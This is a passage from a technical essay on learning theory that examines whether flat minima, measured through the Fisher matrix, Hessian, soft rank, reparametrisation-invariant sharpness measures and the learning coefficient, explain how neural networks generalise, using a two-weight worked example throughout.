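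They tested Takeuchi's formula on small networks. In one experiment they trained networks with a single hidden layer on 2,000 images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and varied either the number of hidden units or the share of random labels. The formula followed the measured gap more closely than the parameter count did. Across a wider range of small networks, it also followed the gap much more closely than the trace of the Hessian did. Because most eigenvalues of H were close to zero, they discarded the small ones before inverting the matrix.

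Naganuma and colleagues extended the test to more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures. They argue that the formula applies near the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network's weights change so little during training that its outputs are almost linear in them. They judged closeness to this regime by the number of weights per training example, but acknowledge that a high number is not enough to guarantee it. In large networks they used the ratio tr(C)/tr(F), a substitute proposed by Thomas and colleagues that takes less computation. The rank correlation with the gap was between 0.59 and 0.98 in the ten settings they considered close to the regime, and between −0.63 and 0.93 in five settings with tiny networks.

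The classical formula's numerical value is meaningless for such networks. One of them had 3,358 weights per example, so with C = H the formula would predict a gap of 3,358 nats. Assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats. The derivation assumes a unique minimum, an invertible H and many more examples than parameters, and at least the last assumption fails for this network.

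Both studies also estimated the matrices from held-out data, Thomas and colleagues from the test set and Naganuma and colleagues from validation data. A confident mistake on a held-out example produces both a large gradient and a large loss, so the trace of C partly measures the held-out loss it is meant to predict. The studies' correlations support Takeuchi's account of where the gap comes from, but they don't show that one can predict the gap from the training set.

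### From a parameter count to the soft rank

Weight decay brings the size of the curvature back into the estimate. It adds λI to the Hessian, which holds the weights in place even where the data don't. The expected gap becomes about tr(C(H + λI)⁻¹)/n, and if C and H both equal F, this is

tr(F(F + λI)⁻¹)/n = soft rank/n.

Each direction now contributes λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ) to the count instead of 1, so once its curvature is far above λ, increasing the curvature further barely changes the count. For the two networks with a trace of 10, with λ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the predicted gap is 0.0001 for the network with one sharp direction and 0.0091 for the network with a hundred moderately sharp ones.

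Shoham and colleagues prove this result in *Flatness After All?*, assuming the conditions that make F, H and C equal at θ*, which now means the weights that minimise the penalised loss on the population. These conditions are calibration, exponential-family outputs, and errors and uncertainty that are uncorrelated with the outputs' derivatives. The proof also assumes the classical conditions and that the number of examples grows without limit. The soft rank divided by n is then an upper bound on the expected gap. It slightly exceeds the gap because weight decay leaves the log loss with a non-zero average gradient g at θ*. The gap depends on the covariance of the gradients around this average, C − ggᵀ, which is smaller than C. The difference between the bound and the gap vanishes as λ approaches zero, as long as θ* stays bounded.

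For networks that are not calibrated, they use the finding of Thomas and colleagues that C is roughly proportional to F. If C = αF, the estimate becomes

gap ≈ α × soft rank/n, with α = tr(C)/tr(F).

This corrects the simpler substitute, tr(C)/tr(F), which keeps α but omits the soft rank. If C = αF, then tr(CF⁻¹) is kα, where k is the number of directions Thomas and colleagues keep, while the ratio of the traces is just α. The missing factor k varies from one network to another, although Thomas and colleagues expected it to be constant. Shoham and colleagues found that the uncorrected ratio severely underestimated the gap. They also use the weight decay from training in place of an arbitrary threshold, by which Thomas and colleagues had discarded eigenvalues below a thousandth of the largest.

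Shoham and colleagues then tested how well the soft rank and three other summaries of F, all computed from training data, predicted the gap. They trained a small convolutional network and networks with one or two hidden layers on shrunken images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of training examples (5,000 to 20,000) and the strength of weight decay. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each summary and the gap, which is the share of pairs of networks that are in the same order by both measures minus the share that are in opposite orders.

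| Summary of F | Argument that leads to it | Correlation with the gap | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | Classical estimate with weight decay | 0.84 | 92% |
| Log determinant, relative to weight decay | Description length, Bayesian evidence, PAC-Bayes with the best noise | 0.82 | 91% |
| Trace | PAC-Bayes with equal noise | 0.28 | 64% |
| Largest eigenvalue | PAC-Bayes with the worst step | 0.08 | 54% |

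The soft rank and the log determinant performed almost equally well, which is unsurprising because, as an eigenvalue grows, both rise quickly at first and then level off. The two summaries without this property did much worse, and the largest eigenvalue was hardly better than chance.

Part of this advantage may come from the weight-decay strength λ, which appears in the soft rank and the log determinant but not in the trace or the largest eigenvalue. λ ranged over a factor of ten million, and strong weight decay reduces overfitting whatever the shape of the minimum. Even with the crude diagonal approximation, which still contains λ, the log determinant had a correlation of 0.72, well above that of the exact trace. The published comparison has no baseline using λ alone, which would show how much the eigenvalues add.

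The networks were also small. The one with a single hidden layer had roughly 4,200 weights, fewer than the number of examples in the smallest training set. The classical estimate should work best in these conditions, which are far from those of a modern network with many more weights than examples.

### Overconfidence

The factor α, a classifier's squared error divided by the uncertainty in its predictions, can differ greatly between training data and new data. Suppose a two-class network always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99, and is right on every training example but on only 90% of new ones. Then α is about 0.01 on the training data and 9.9 on new data. If the network's confidence rises to 0.999 and its decisions stay the same, α on new data rises to about 100. With a confidence of 0.9, the network would be calibrated on new data, and α would be 1 there.

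Meanwhile, F shrinks as the network grows more confident, and the soft rank shrinks with it. The network therefore looks flatter on its training data while its loss on new data gets worse. Shoham and colleagues conclude that training data can reveal only the part of the generalisation gap that depends on the soft rank. In their experiments, the soft rank predicted the gap better among well-calibrated networks than among heavily overfitted ones.

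### When sharp minima are better

In the classical theory, sharp minima are better for finding the best weights, as opposed to just making good predictions. The covariance of the shift gives an expected squared distance between θ̂ and θ* of tr(H⁻¹CH⁻¹)/n, which is tr(H⁻¹)/n when C = H. A direction with curvature 10 then adds 0.1/n, and one with curvature 0.01 adds 100/n. Statisticians who want precise parameter estimates therefore design experiments to minimise tr(H⁻¹), which makes the minimum sharp.

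Large errors along flat directions do little harm to predictions on the same task, but they may do more harm on another task, for which the same directions could be sharp. In transfer learning, a network trained on one task serves as the starting point for another. Shoham and colleagues infer that the best minimum for transfer learning depends on how similar the two tasks' Fisher matrices are.

### The picture of a shifted loss

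Many papers explain the benefit of flatness with a sketch, and Keskar and colleagues included a well-known version in their 2016 paper. It shows the training loss and the test loss as two curves of the same shape, one shifted slightly sideways. At the bottom of a wide valley in the training loss, the test loss is only a little higher, but in a narrow valley the same shift makes it much higher. For a shift s and curvature H, the test loss is higher by ½Hs², so the gap is proportional to the sharpness.

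The sketch assumes that the shift is equally large in both valleys. In the classical theory, the shift in one weight has variance C/(H²n), where C is the gradient noise, H is the curvature and n is the number of training examples. The average rise in loss on new data is then C/(2Hn). If C = H, the rise is the same in both valleys, because the smaller shift in the sharp valley exactly cancels the effect of its steeper walls. If C is the same in both valleys, the rise is smaller in the sharp valley. The shift is equally large in both only if C grows as the square of H.

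This does happen in some models. Take a Gaussian model with an unknown mean and a fixed variance β², and let the data have variance v. Then H = 1/β² and C = v/β⁴, so the variance of the shift is v/n for any β², and the gap is v/(β²n). If v = 9, a model with β² = 9 has the correct variance and a gap of 1/n. With β² = 1, the model is overconfident, its minimum is nine times as sharp, and the gap is 9/n. Here the sharper minimum has the larger gap, as in the sketch, because the model is overconfident. In a softmax classifier, however, confident predictions shrink F, so overconfidence can make the minimum look flatter.

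The sketch also leaves out half of the expected gap. In the derivation above, the minimum of the training loss is both shifted from the minimum of the population loss and lower than it. These two differences contribute equally to the expected gap, but the sketch shows only the shift because its two curves have the same height. Finally, whether a valley looks wide or narrow in the sketch depends on how one measures distance between weights. In a neural network, many settings of the weights can give the same function, and the valley can have very different widths at those settings.

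## Does rescaling the weights make flatness meaningless?

A network can become far sharper without changing its predictions. This is the basis of the best-known objection to flatness as an explanation of generalisation, which Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues made in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). Two settings of the weights that compute the same function have the same loss on new data. If a flatness measure gives them very different values, it depends on something that doesn't affect generalisation.

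### The rescaling construction

Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Dividing the next layer's weights by α cancels the change. In a network with one hidden layer, the weights (θ₁, θ₂) and (αθ₁, θ₂/α) therefore compute the same function for every α > 0. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more general version, in which each hidden unit has its own scaling factor. A layer with 1,000 hidden units then has a 1,000-dimensional family of equivalent weights.

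Since the loss is the same at both settings, the chain rule gives

H(αθ₁, θ₂/α) = D H(θ₁, θ₂) D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each weight in the first layer and α for each weight in the second. F follows the same rule. In the two-weight model, α = 10 takes (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). This divides the curvature along a by 100 and multiplies the curvature along b by 100, which is why the top eigenvalue of F is 0.393 at the first setting but 19.7 at the second. If 73.1% of the labels are 1, both settings are minima and H = F, so the training loss becomes sharper by the same amount.

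Dinh and colleagues apply the construction to several definitions of flatness. An extreme enough α makes the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian exceed any given number, so no level of sharpness on these measures rules out good generalisation. A measure that ignores a few large eigenvalues has largely the same problem. In a deeper network, one can shrink every layer except the smallest and enlarge that one to compensate. If the Hessian has rank 800 and the smallest layer has 100 weights, at least 700 eigenvalues grow without limit as the other layers shrink.

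The measure that Keskar and colleagues used, the highest loss in a small region around the weights, fails for a different reason. Rescaling can bring one layer's weights so close to zero that the region includes weights for which the network's output does not depend on its input. At (1, 1) in the two-weight model, the highest loss within a distance of 0.1 is 0.002 above the minimum. At (10, 0.1), a region of the same size includes b = 0, where the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.111 above the minimum. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with a version of the measure that takes the highest loss over a random subspace only.

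Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define a minimum's flatness as the volume of the connected region around it with similar error, which makes all minima equally flat. In the two-weight model, the region is a strip between two hyperbolas, ab = c₁ and ab = c₂. The part of the strip between a = 1 and a = 2 has the same area as the part between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that this region has infinite volume for every minimum of a ReLU network with non-zero layers.

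Rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large, but not arbitrarily small. If ab = 1, then a² + b² is at least 2, so the top eigenvalue of F can't fall below 0.393. In a network with one hidden layer, let T₁ and T₂ be the parts of the Hessian's trace that belong to each layer. Rescaling by α changes the trace to T₁/α² + T₂α², whose minimum over α, 2√(T₁T₂), is the same for every rescaled version of the network. The construction therefore refutes the claim that all sharp minima generalise badly, but not the claim that very flat minima generalise well. It also doesn't show that sharpness is unrelated to generalisation among the minima that training finds.

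### Changing coordinates

Dinh and colleagues' second argument applies to every kind of model. It relies on describing the same weights with different coordinates. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes this reparametrisation from a symmetry such as rescaling, which relates two points in one weight space. At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian transforms in the same way as F when the coordinates change.

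Changing the parameter can reverse which of two solutions is flatter. Suppose one coin has a 0.5 probability of heads and another has a probability of 0.731. If the parameter is the logit, their curvatures are 0.25 and 0.197, so the second is flatter. If the parameter is the probability itself, the curvatures are 4 and 5.09, so the second is sharper.

Some networks are trained in new coordinates in practice. Weight normalisation writes a weight vector as w = s·v/‖v‖ and trains the scale s and the vector v separately. Multiplying v by α leaves w unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to v by α². A minimum can therefore be made as flat or as sharp in v as one likes, so the lower limit on sharpness disappears.

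Flatness could still be related to generalisation in the coordinates that practitioners normally use. But the explanation would have to involve those coordinates, for instance through how training or weight decay depends on them.

### Why F alone does not answer the objection

The curvature of the KL divergence in a direction δ is

δᵀFδ / δᵀδ.

The largest eigenvalue is the maximum of this ratio, and the trace is its sum over any complete set of perpendicular directions. The numerator is twice the predicted divergence, which is the same in any coordinates by the coordinate rule for F, but the denominator is the squared Euclidean length of the step, which depends on the coordinates we use.

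For example, adding 0.01 to b at (1, 1) changes the predictions exactly as much as adding 0.001 to b at (10, 0.1). Both steps have a predicted divergence of 0.0000098, but the squared length of the second is a hundred times smaller, so the curvature along b is a hundred times greater at (10, 0.1). Using F in place of H therefore doesn't solve the rescaling problem. A solution has to replace the Euclidean length with another measure of step size.

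Averaging the loss over a neighbourhood doesn't remove the dependence on parametrisation either. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, accept that simple sharpness measures have this dependence, and present local entropy as a way to resolve the ambiguity. Local entropy usually averages e^(−loss) over nearby weights, counting those at a greater Euclidean distance less. In the two-weight model, with a Gaussian neighbourhood of standard deviation 0.1, the log of this average is lower than −loss at the centre by about 0.002 at (1, 1) and about 0.09 at (10, 0.1). The ambiguity remains because the neighbourhood is Euclidean.

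### Using the size of the weights

Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, drop the denominator and use the weights themselves as the direction. Their squared Fisher–Rao norm is

θᵀFθ.

Multiplying every weight by 1 + ε causes a KL divergence of about ½ε²θᵀFθ. In the two-weight model, the inner product of the score and the weights is 2ab(y − p), so the squared norm θᵀFθ is 4(ab)²p(1 − p), which is 0.786 at both settings.

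This invariance extends to a whole class of networks. In a ReLU network with L hidden layers and no bias terms, multiplying one layer by 1 + ε multiplies the output by 1 + ε. Adding up the effects of all L + 1 layers gives

θᵀFθ = (L + 1)² E[fᵀΣf],

where f is the vector of logits and Σ is diag(p) − ppᵀ. The right-hand side contains the outputs but not the weights. Any two settings that compute the same function therefore have the same norm, whatever symmetry connects them.

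However, the norm measures only one direction, and moving along it changes the network's confidence but not which class is most probable. In the two-weight model, the squared norm rises from 0.786 at ab = 1 to 1.68 at ab = 2, then falls to 0.018 at ab = 10 as the predictions saturate. The norm also changes under non-linear changes of coordinates. For the coin with a 0.731 chance of heads, the squared norm is 0.197 if the parameter is the logit and 2.72 if it is the probability.

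Adaptive sharpness, which Jungmin Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps all directions but measures each step relative to the size of the weight. In the form that da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, give, it is the largest rise in loss over all changes δ with

Σ (δᵢ/|θᵢ|)² ≤ ρ².

Substituting δᵢ = |θᵢ|uᵢ turns this into an ordinary search over u. The largest rise in the loss is then about ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue of SHS, where S is the diagonal matrix of weight sizes |θᵢ|. In the two-weight model this eigenvalue is 0.393 at both settings. With this scaling, a weight of exactly zero can't move, even if the loss depends strongly on it.

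Henning Petzka and colleagues proposed relative flatness in the same year. They split the generalisation gap into two parts, one for how well the training data represent the population and one for how robust the network's features are, and derived the measure from the second. For a layer with one output and weights w, it is

‖w‖² tr(H_w),

where H_w is the Hessian for that layer's weights. For several outputs, it is the sum of ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ tr(H_st) over all pairs of output units s and t, where w_s holds the weights into unit s and H_st is the matching block of the Hessian. For the second layer of the two-weight model, it is b² × 0.197a², or 0.197 whenever ab = 1.

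At a minimum of the two-weight model, the Fisher–Rao norm, adaptive sharpness and relative flatness are all multiples of (ab)²p(1 − p), so they rank functions in the same order. In larger networks their rankings can differ, because they combine the directions in weight space differently.

### The symmetries of transformers

Transformers have many more symmetries than rescaling. In an attention layer, a score for each pair of tokens determines how much information passes between them. The score depends on the query and key weight matrices only through the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix. Multiplying the first by any invertible matrix A and the second by A⁻¹ therefore leaves every score unchanged. With a head dimension of 64, choosing A involves 4,096 free parameters, compared with 64 for rescaling each dimension separately.

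Adaptive sharpness and relative flatness can differ between weights that give the same output, as in a model whose logit is g₁h₁ + g₂h₂. With g = h = (1, 0), the logit is 1. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees to g = h = (0.707, 0.707) changes neither the logit nor the eigenvalues of F, but the top eigenvalue of SHS, the basis of adaptive sharpness, falls from 0.393 to 0.197. Relative flatness for the weights g is 0.197 before and after the rotation, but 0.393 at g = (1, 0) and h = (1, 1), where the logit is also 1.

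da Silva and colleagues therefore treat all equivalent settings as a single point in a new space, called a quotient manifold. They define the length of a step so that moving to an equivalent setting doesn't alter it, and then search for the largest rise in loss along geodesics, the counterparts of straight lines in a curved space. To first order, the result is adaptive sharpness.

For larger steps, the choice of path matters. In the two-weight model, suppose the squared length of a small step is δa²/a² + δb²/b². Starting from ab = 1, a straight path of length 0.5 reaches at most ab = 1.83 and raises the loss by 0.059. A geodesic of the same length reaches ab = 2.03 and raises the loss by 0.087. Both results are the same whether the path starts at (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). da Silva and colleagues report that the higher-order terms were crucial for recovering a correlation with generalisation in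 transformers.

### Curvature relative to a metric

Kristiadi and colleagues solve the coordinate problem in general. They choose a metric G, a matrix that defines the squared length of a step as δᵀGδ, and measure curvature with

G⁻¹H.

If a metric G changes with the coordinates by the same rule as F, the trace, determinant and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H at a minimum stay the same. G can be any metric, including the Euclidean one. For the coin with a 0.731 chance of heads, changing the parameter from the logit to the probability raises G from 1 to 25.9 and the curvature from 0.197 to 5.09, so the ratio of curvature to G stays at 0.197.

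Shoham and colleagues leave symmetries to future work, and the Euclidean metric, G = I, doesn't resolve the rescaling problem. The top eigenvalue still differs between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because these are different points rather than one point in two coordinate systems. A metric with 1/a² and 1/b² on its diagonal gives a top eigenvalue of 0.393 at both points, since it measures steps relative to the size of the weights. The answer therefore depends on the metric, which they argue should suit the purpose, such as prediction or parameter estimation.

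F is not a metric, although it is an obvious candidate because it measures steps by how much they change the predictions. A metric must give every non-zero step a positive length, and F gives zero length to any step along a symmetry. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* uses the Euclidean metric to deal with the same problem in attention layers.

A common remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to F, giving G = F + λI. If H = F, the trace of G⁻¹H is the soft rank, which still depends somewhat on scaling. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.80 at (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1).

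Jang, Lee and colleagues, in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry* (2022), use F differently. They measure how much the loss can change per unit of change in the predictions:

average of gᵢᵀF†gᵢ = tr(F†C).

Here gᵢ is the loss gradient for training example i, and F† is the pseudo-inverse of F, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. The term gᵢᵀF†gᵢ is the largest value of (gᵢᵀδ)²/δᵀFδ. The numerator is the squared first-order change in the loss, and the denominator is twice the predicted KL divergence. Neither depends on the coordinates, so the measure is invariant under reparametrisation and symmetries.

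The measure contains gradients but no Hessian. In the two-weight model, it equals the average squared error divided by p(1 − p), the ratio that describes overconfidence. It is 1 at any minimum, but 14.8 at a = b = √5 if 90% of the labels are 1. Jang and colleagues point out that replacing F with H gives an expression very similar to Takeuchi's estimate of the generalisation gap, which connects the measure to generalisation, but not through flatness alone.

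### The price of full invariance

If F is the metric and the conditions for H = F hold, then F⁻¹H is the identity matrix. Its trace is the number of weights, however sharp or flat the solution is. If F is singular, the pseudo-inverse gives

tr(F†F) = Σ 1 over the non-zero eigenvalues = rank of F.

Every direction that changes the predictions to second order now has a curvature of 1, because the same matrix measures both the curvature and the step length.

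If a number depends only on F and no change of coordinates can alter it, it must be a function of F's rank. To show this, we can take the eigenvectors of F as axes and multiply the coordinate along each one with a non-zero eigenvalue λᵢ by √λᵢ. In the new coordinates, F is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, with as many ones as its rank. Any two solutions where F has the same rank therefore have the same F in suitable coordinates, so the number must be the same for both.

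The table gives the measures for three minima of the two-weight model. The first two compute the same function, and the third computes a different one, which predicts a probability of 0.881. At each minimum, the label frequency matches the predicted probability, so F, H and C are equal.

| Measure | a = b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 | a = b = √2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of F | 0.393 | 19.7 | 0.420 |
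| Squared Fisher–Rao norm, θᵀFθ | 0.786 | 0.786 | 1.68 |
| Top eigenvalue of SHS (adaptive sharpness) | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.840 |
| Relative flatness of the second layer | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| Soft rank with λ = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| tr(F†C) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tr(F†H) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The measures that distinguish the third minimum from the first all use something besides F. The Fisher–Rao norm, adaptive sharpness and relative flatness also use the weights, and the soft rank also uses the strength of weight decay. Whether each measure should predict generalisation depends on the reason for including that extra quantity.

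In the classical theory, the rank is the parameter count that determines the expected gap for a correct model. But in a network with many more weights than examples, F can have a rank close to its maximum, n(K − 1). The predicted gap is then about K − 1, or 9 nats for ten classes, whatever the network has learned. This is far above the 2.3-nat loss of uniform guessing.

If H differs from F, tr(F†H) can vary between solutions of equal rank, but because it uses a pseudo-inverse, it may also change when the weights are reparametrised. Suppose F has diagonal entries 1 and 0 and H is the identity, so that tr(F†H) is 1. The loss then curves in a direction along which the KL divergence between predictions has no second-order term. In new coordinates u₁ and u₂, where the weights are w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁ + u₂, F stays the same but the diagonal entries of H become 2 and 1, so tr(F†H) rises to 2.

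### A test case from 2026

In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) propose tr(F⁻¹H) as a sharpness measure that answers Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection. They argue that stochastic gradient descent favours minima where this measure is small, and that these minima generalise better.

Their proof of invariance assumes that F has no zero eigenvalues. ReLU networks, which they use in their experiments on MNIST, violate this assumption because of the rescaling symmetry. They also assume that the training loss is exactly zero at every minimum. A softmax classifier can't reach a log loss of zero with finite weights, and F shrinks to zero as the loss approaches zero.

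The argument about training estimates how much probability gradient descent assigns to the basin around each minimum. A Gaussian integral gives a mass proportional to 1/√(det H). Ahmed and colleagues replace H with F⁻¹H in this formula, but concede that "the basin mass itself depends only on" the Hessian. The replacement can change the relative masses of two minima. For example, if a model with one weight has F = H = 1 at one minimum and F = H = 4 at another, the integral gives the first twice the mass of the second. The rewritten formula gives them equal mass, because F⁻¹H is 1 at both.

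Their generalisation bound has the wrong direction. The sharpness measure is in the denominator, so the printed bound falls as sharpness rises, although the text describes it as increasing. On MNIST, their measured sharpness rose from 388 with batches of 32 to 71,656 with batches of 512, so with everything else fixed, the sharper network would have the better guarantee.

The error comes from the PAC-Bayes penalty for noise in the weights. With x as the noise variance divided by the prior variance, the penalty contains x − 1 − log x, which the proof replaces with x on the assumption that x is larger. That is true only if x is at least 0.37. At x = 0.01, the correct value is 3.6. The proof thus gives very small noise almost no penalty, but a sharp minimum requires small noise, and the penalty for it is why PAC-Bayes bounds favour flat minima.

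The experiments don't test the invariant measure either. Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonals of H and F, and add a damping constant to each entry of F:

Σ Hᵢᵢ/(Fᵢᵢ + λ).

They acknowledge that this estimate is not fully invariant. Without damping, rescaling individual weights would not change it, because Hᵢᵢ and Fᵢᵢ would change by the same factor. In the two-weight model, the undamped estimate would be 2 at both settings, although the rank is 1. With damping of λ = 0.01, it is 1.90 at (1, 1) and 1.16 at (10, 0.1).

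In the paper's MNIST results, the estimate is also about 500 times the ordinary trace of the Hessian at all three batch sizes, even though the trace varies by a factor of about 180. The estimate therefore adds almost no information to the Euclidean measure it was meant to replace. This would happen if the damping constant λ were much larger than the entries of F, since the estimate would then be the trace divided by λ. But the only value the paper gives for λ, 10⁻⁶, would imply a much larger ratio.

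### Weight decay and training

Shoham and colleagues accept that sharpness depends on scaling, but argue that trained networks cannot have arbitrary scaling. They point out that Dinh and colleagues' rescaling preserves the log loss but not the weight-decay penalty. In the two-weight model, the penalty ½λ(a² + b²) is about fifty times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), so (10, 0.1) is not a minimum of the penalised loss. Among all settings with the same positive value of ab, the penalty is smallest where |a| = |b|. The trace of F is smallest there too, because it is also proportional to a² + b².

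In larger networks, weight decay still selects a scaling, but not always the flattest one. With one hidden layer, the penalty is smallest when the two layers have equal norms, whereas the trace of the Hessian is smallest when T₁ = T₂. Rotating an attention head's queries and keys doesn't change the penalty, but it doesn't change the eigenvalues of H or F either.

Shoham and colleagues add that the soft rank remains well behaved as weight decay weakens, because it approaches the rank of H, which rescaling can't change. With λ = 0.001, the soft rank is 0.997 at (1, 1) and 0.99995 at (10, 0.1). The largest eigenvalue and the trace have no limit that is unaffected by rescaling.

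The weight-decay reply fails for weights that feed into a normalisation layer. Multiplying all these weights by a constant c > 0 leaves the function unchanged, so reducing c always lowers the penalty, and the penalised loss has no minimum. As c shrinks, the curvature grows as 1/c². Gradient steps counteract this shrinkage because the gradient is perpendicular to these weights, so each step makes them slightly longer. The scale at which the two effects balance depends on the learning rate and the strength of weight decay.

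Even without weight decay, training restricts the scaling. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the loss gradient is always perpendicular to the directions in which a symmetry moves the weights. In a small attention model, the share of the gradient along these directions was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, compared with 0.35 for a random vector.

In the two-weight model, the gradient is proportional to (b, a), which is orthogonal to the symmetry direction (a, −b). With very small steps, a² − b² therefore stays constant throughout training. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.1) ends close to the balanced solution, with a top eigenvalue of 0.396. To end at (10, 0.1), training would have to start with a² − b² = 99.99.

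Larger steps tend to balance the weights. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit and η is the learning rate, one step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g². With one example per step, g never settles at zero, so the imbalance keeps shrinking even near the minimum. A large learning rate also makes very sharp settings unstable. With full-batch gradient descent, (10, 0.1) is unstable at learning rates above about 0.102, which is 2 divided by its top eigenvalue.

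These effects make the extreme rescalings in Dinh and colleagues' proofs unlikely in ordinary training, but moderate differences in scaling remain and can still distort comparisons between networks. For example, training from (2, 0.1) with very small gradient steps ends at a solution with a top eigenvalue of 0.88. An idealised version of Adam that changes every weight by the same amount keeps a − b constant instead, and ends at a solution with a top eigenvalue of 1.10. The second solution is 26% sharper, though both give the same predictions.

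## What does the Fisher matrix miss in exactly flat directions?

The rank of F is the only part of it that a change of coordinates cannot alter. It counts the directions in which the predictions change to second order. In every other direction the eigenvalue is zero, and F contains no information about whether the predictions stay the same however far the weights move or begin to change a short distance away.

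### Where zero eigenvalues come from

Symmetries are one source, as Ganev shows. In the two-weight model, rescaling gives F a zero eigenvalue wherever a and b aren't both zero.

Unused parts of a network also create exactly flat directions. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights have no effect. Weights attached to an input that is always zero also have no effect. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found that several pixels were never used in their validation set of handwritten digits, so the weights from those pixels made no difference.

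Finally, a direction can be flat because there are too few data to constrain all the weights. Such a direction can stop being flat when the network receives new inputs, whereas a direction that comes from a symmetry stays flat for any inputs.

### Fourth powers and higher

Suppose the loss near a minimum depends on two weights, x and y, and could be x², x² + y⁴ or x² + y⁶. All three losses have the same second derivatives at the minimum, 2 for x and 0 for y. But if the loss may rise by at most 0.0001, y can move any distance in the first case, 0.1 in the second and 0.22 in the third.

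Computing fourth derivatives along the eigenvectors would not fully solve the problem. At a = b = 1 in the two-weight model, the divergence rises as the fourth power of a step along (1, −1), just as x² + y⁴ does along y. But it rises only because a straight step leaves the curve ab = 1, along which the predictions are constant. Measuring the volume of good weights avoids this problem, because a curved valley can have as much volume as a straight one.

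### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which he set out in a 2009 book, describes minima by volume instead of curvature. A model is regular if different weights always give different distributions and F has no zero eigenvalues anywhere. Otherwise it is singular, as almost all neural networks are.

The theory uses the population loss, the average over all the data the network could receive. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose population loss is within ε of the lowest value. Watanabe showed that, as ε approaches zero,

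V(ε) ≈ c ε^κ (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant, κ is the learning coefficient (usually written λ) and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the local version, which applies to the neighbourhood of one minimum.

At an ordinary minimum with d weights, the region is an ellipsoid whose half-widths are proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and κ = d/2. If the loss rises as the 2k-th power of distance along a separate direction, the region's width in that direction is proportional to ε^(1/(2k)), which adds 1/(2k) to κ. An exactly flat direction adds nothing. So if H = F, κ is at least half the rank of F and at most half the number of weights.

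| Loss near the minimum | Zero eigenvalues | Learning coefficient κ | Shrinkage of V when ε falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 0 | 1 | 100 times |
| x² + y⁴ | 1 | 3/4 | 32 times |
| x² + y⁶ | 1 | 2/3 | 22 times |
| x² | 1 | 1/2 | 10 times |
| x²y⁴ | 2 | 1/4 | 3.2 times |

In the last loss, an example from Lau and colleagues, the two weights interact, so their contributions can't be added. To find κ in such cases, one changes to coordinates in which the loss is a product of powers u₁^(2k₁)u₂^(2k₂)…. This change multiplies volumes by u₁^(h₁)u₂^(h₂)…. Then κ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For x²y⁴ no change is needed, and κ is the smaller of 1/2 and 1/4, which is 1/4. For x² + y², substituting x = u and y = uv gives u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |u|, so κ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as expected.

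Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist for analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near each point. ReLU networks aren't analytic at their kinks. Even for analytic functions, finding the coordinates is usually impractical. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes, but only for polynomials in two parameters. For networks with one hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on the local learning coefficient at singular points that an earlier formula did not cover.

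The learning coefficient also avoids the rescaling objection. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates can't alter it. Near the minimum, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants, which affects c but not κ. In the two-weight model, κ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

But κ, like the rank, doesn't depend on the amount of curvature. A direction with curvature 1,000 and one with curvature 0.001 each add 1/2 to κ. The difference in curvature affects c instead, which does depend on the coordinates.

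### The two-weight model at zero

If half of the labels are 1, a = b = 0 is a minimum of the two-weight model. The score is (y − p)(b, a), which is zero there, so F is zero too. F suggests that every direction is equally flat, but the exact divergence from the model at zero is

log cosh(ab/2) ≈ (ab)²/8.

The predictions never change along either axis, because ab stays at zero, but the divergence rises along the diagonal as the fourth power of the distance and reaches 0.01 at a distance of 0.75.

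Now take the square where a and b are both between −1 and 1. The approximation is within about 4% everywhere in it. The divergence is at most ε where |ab| ≤ δ, with δ = √(8ε). This region is a cross with curved edges, and its share of the square is

δ(1 + ln(1/δ)).

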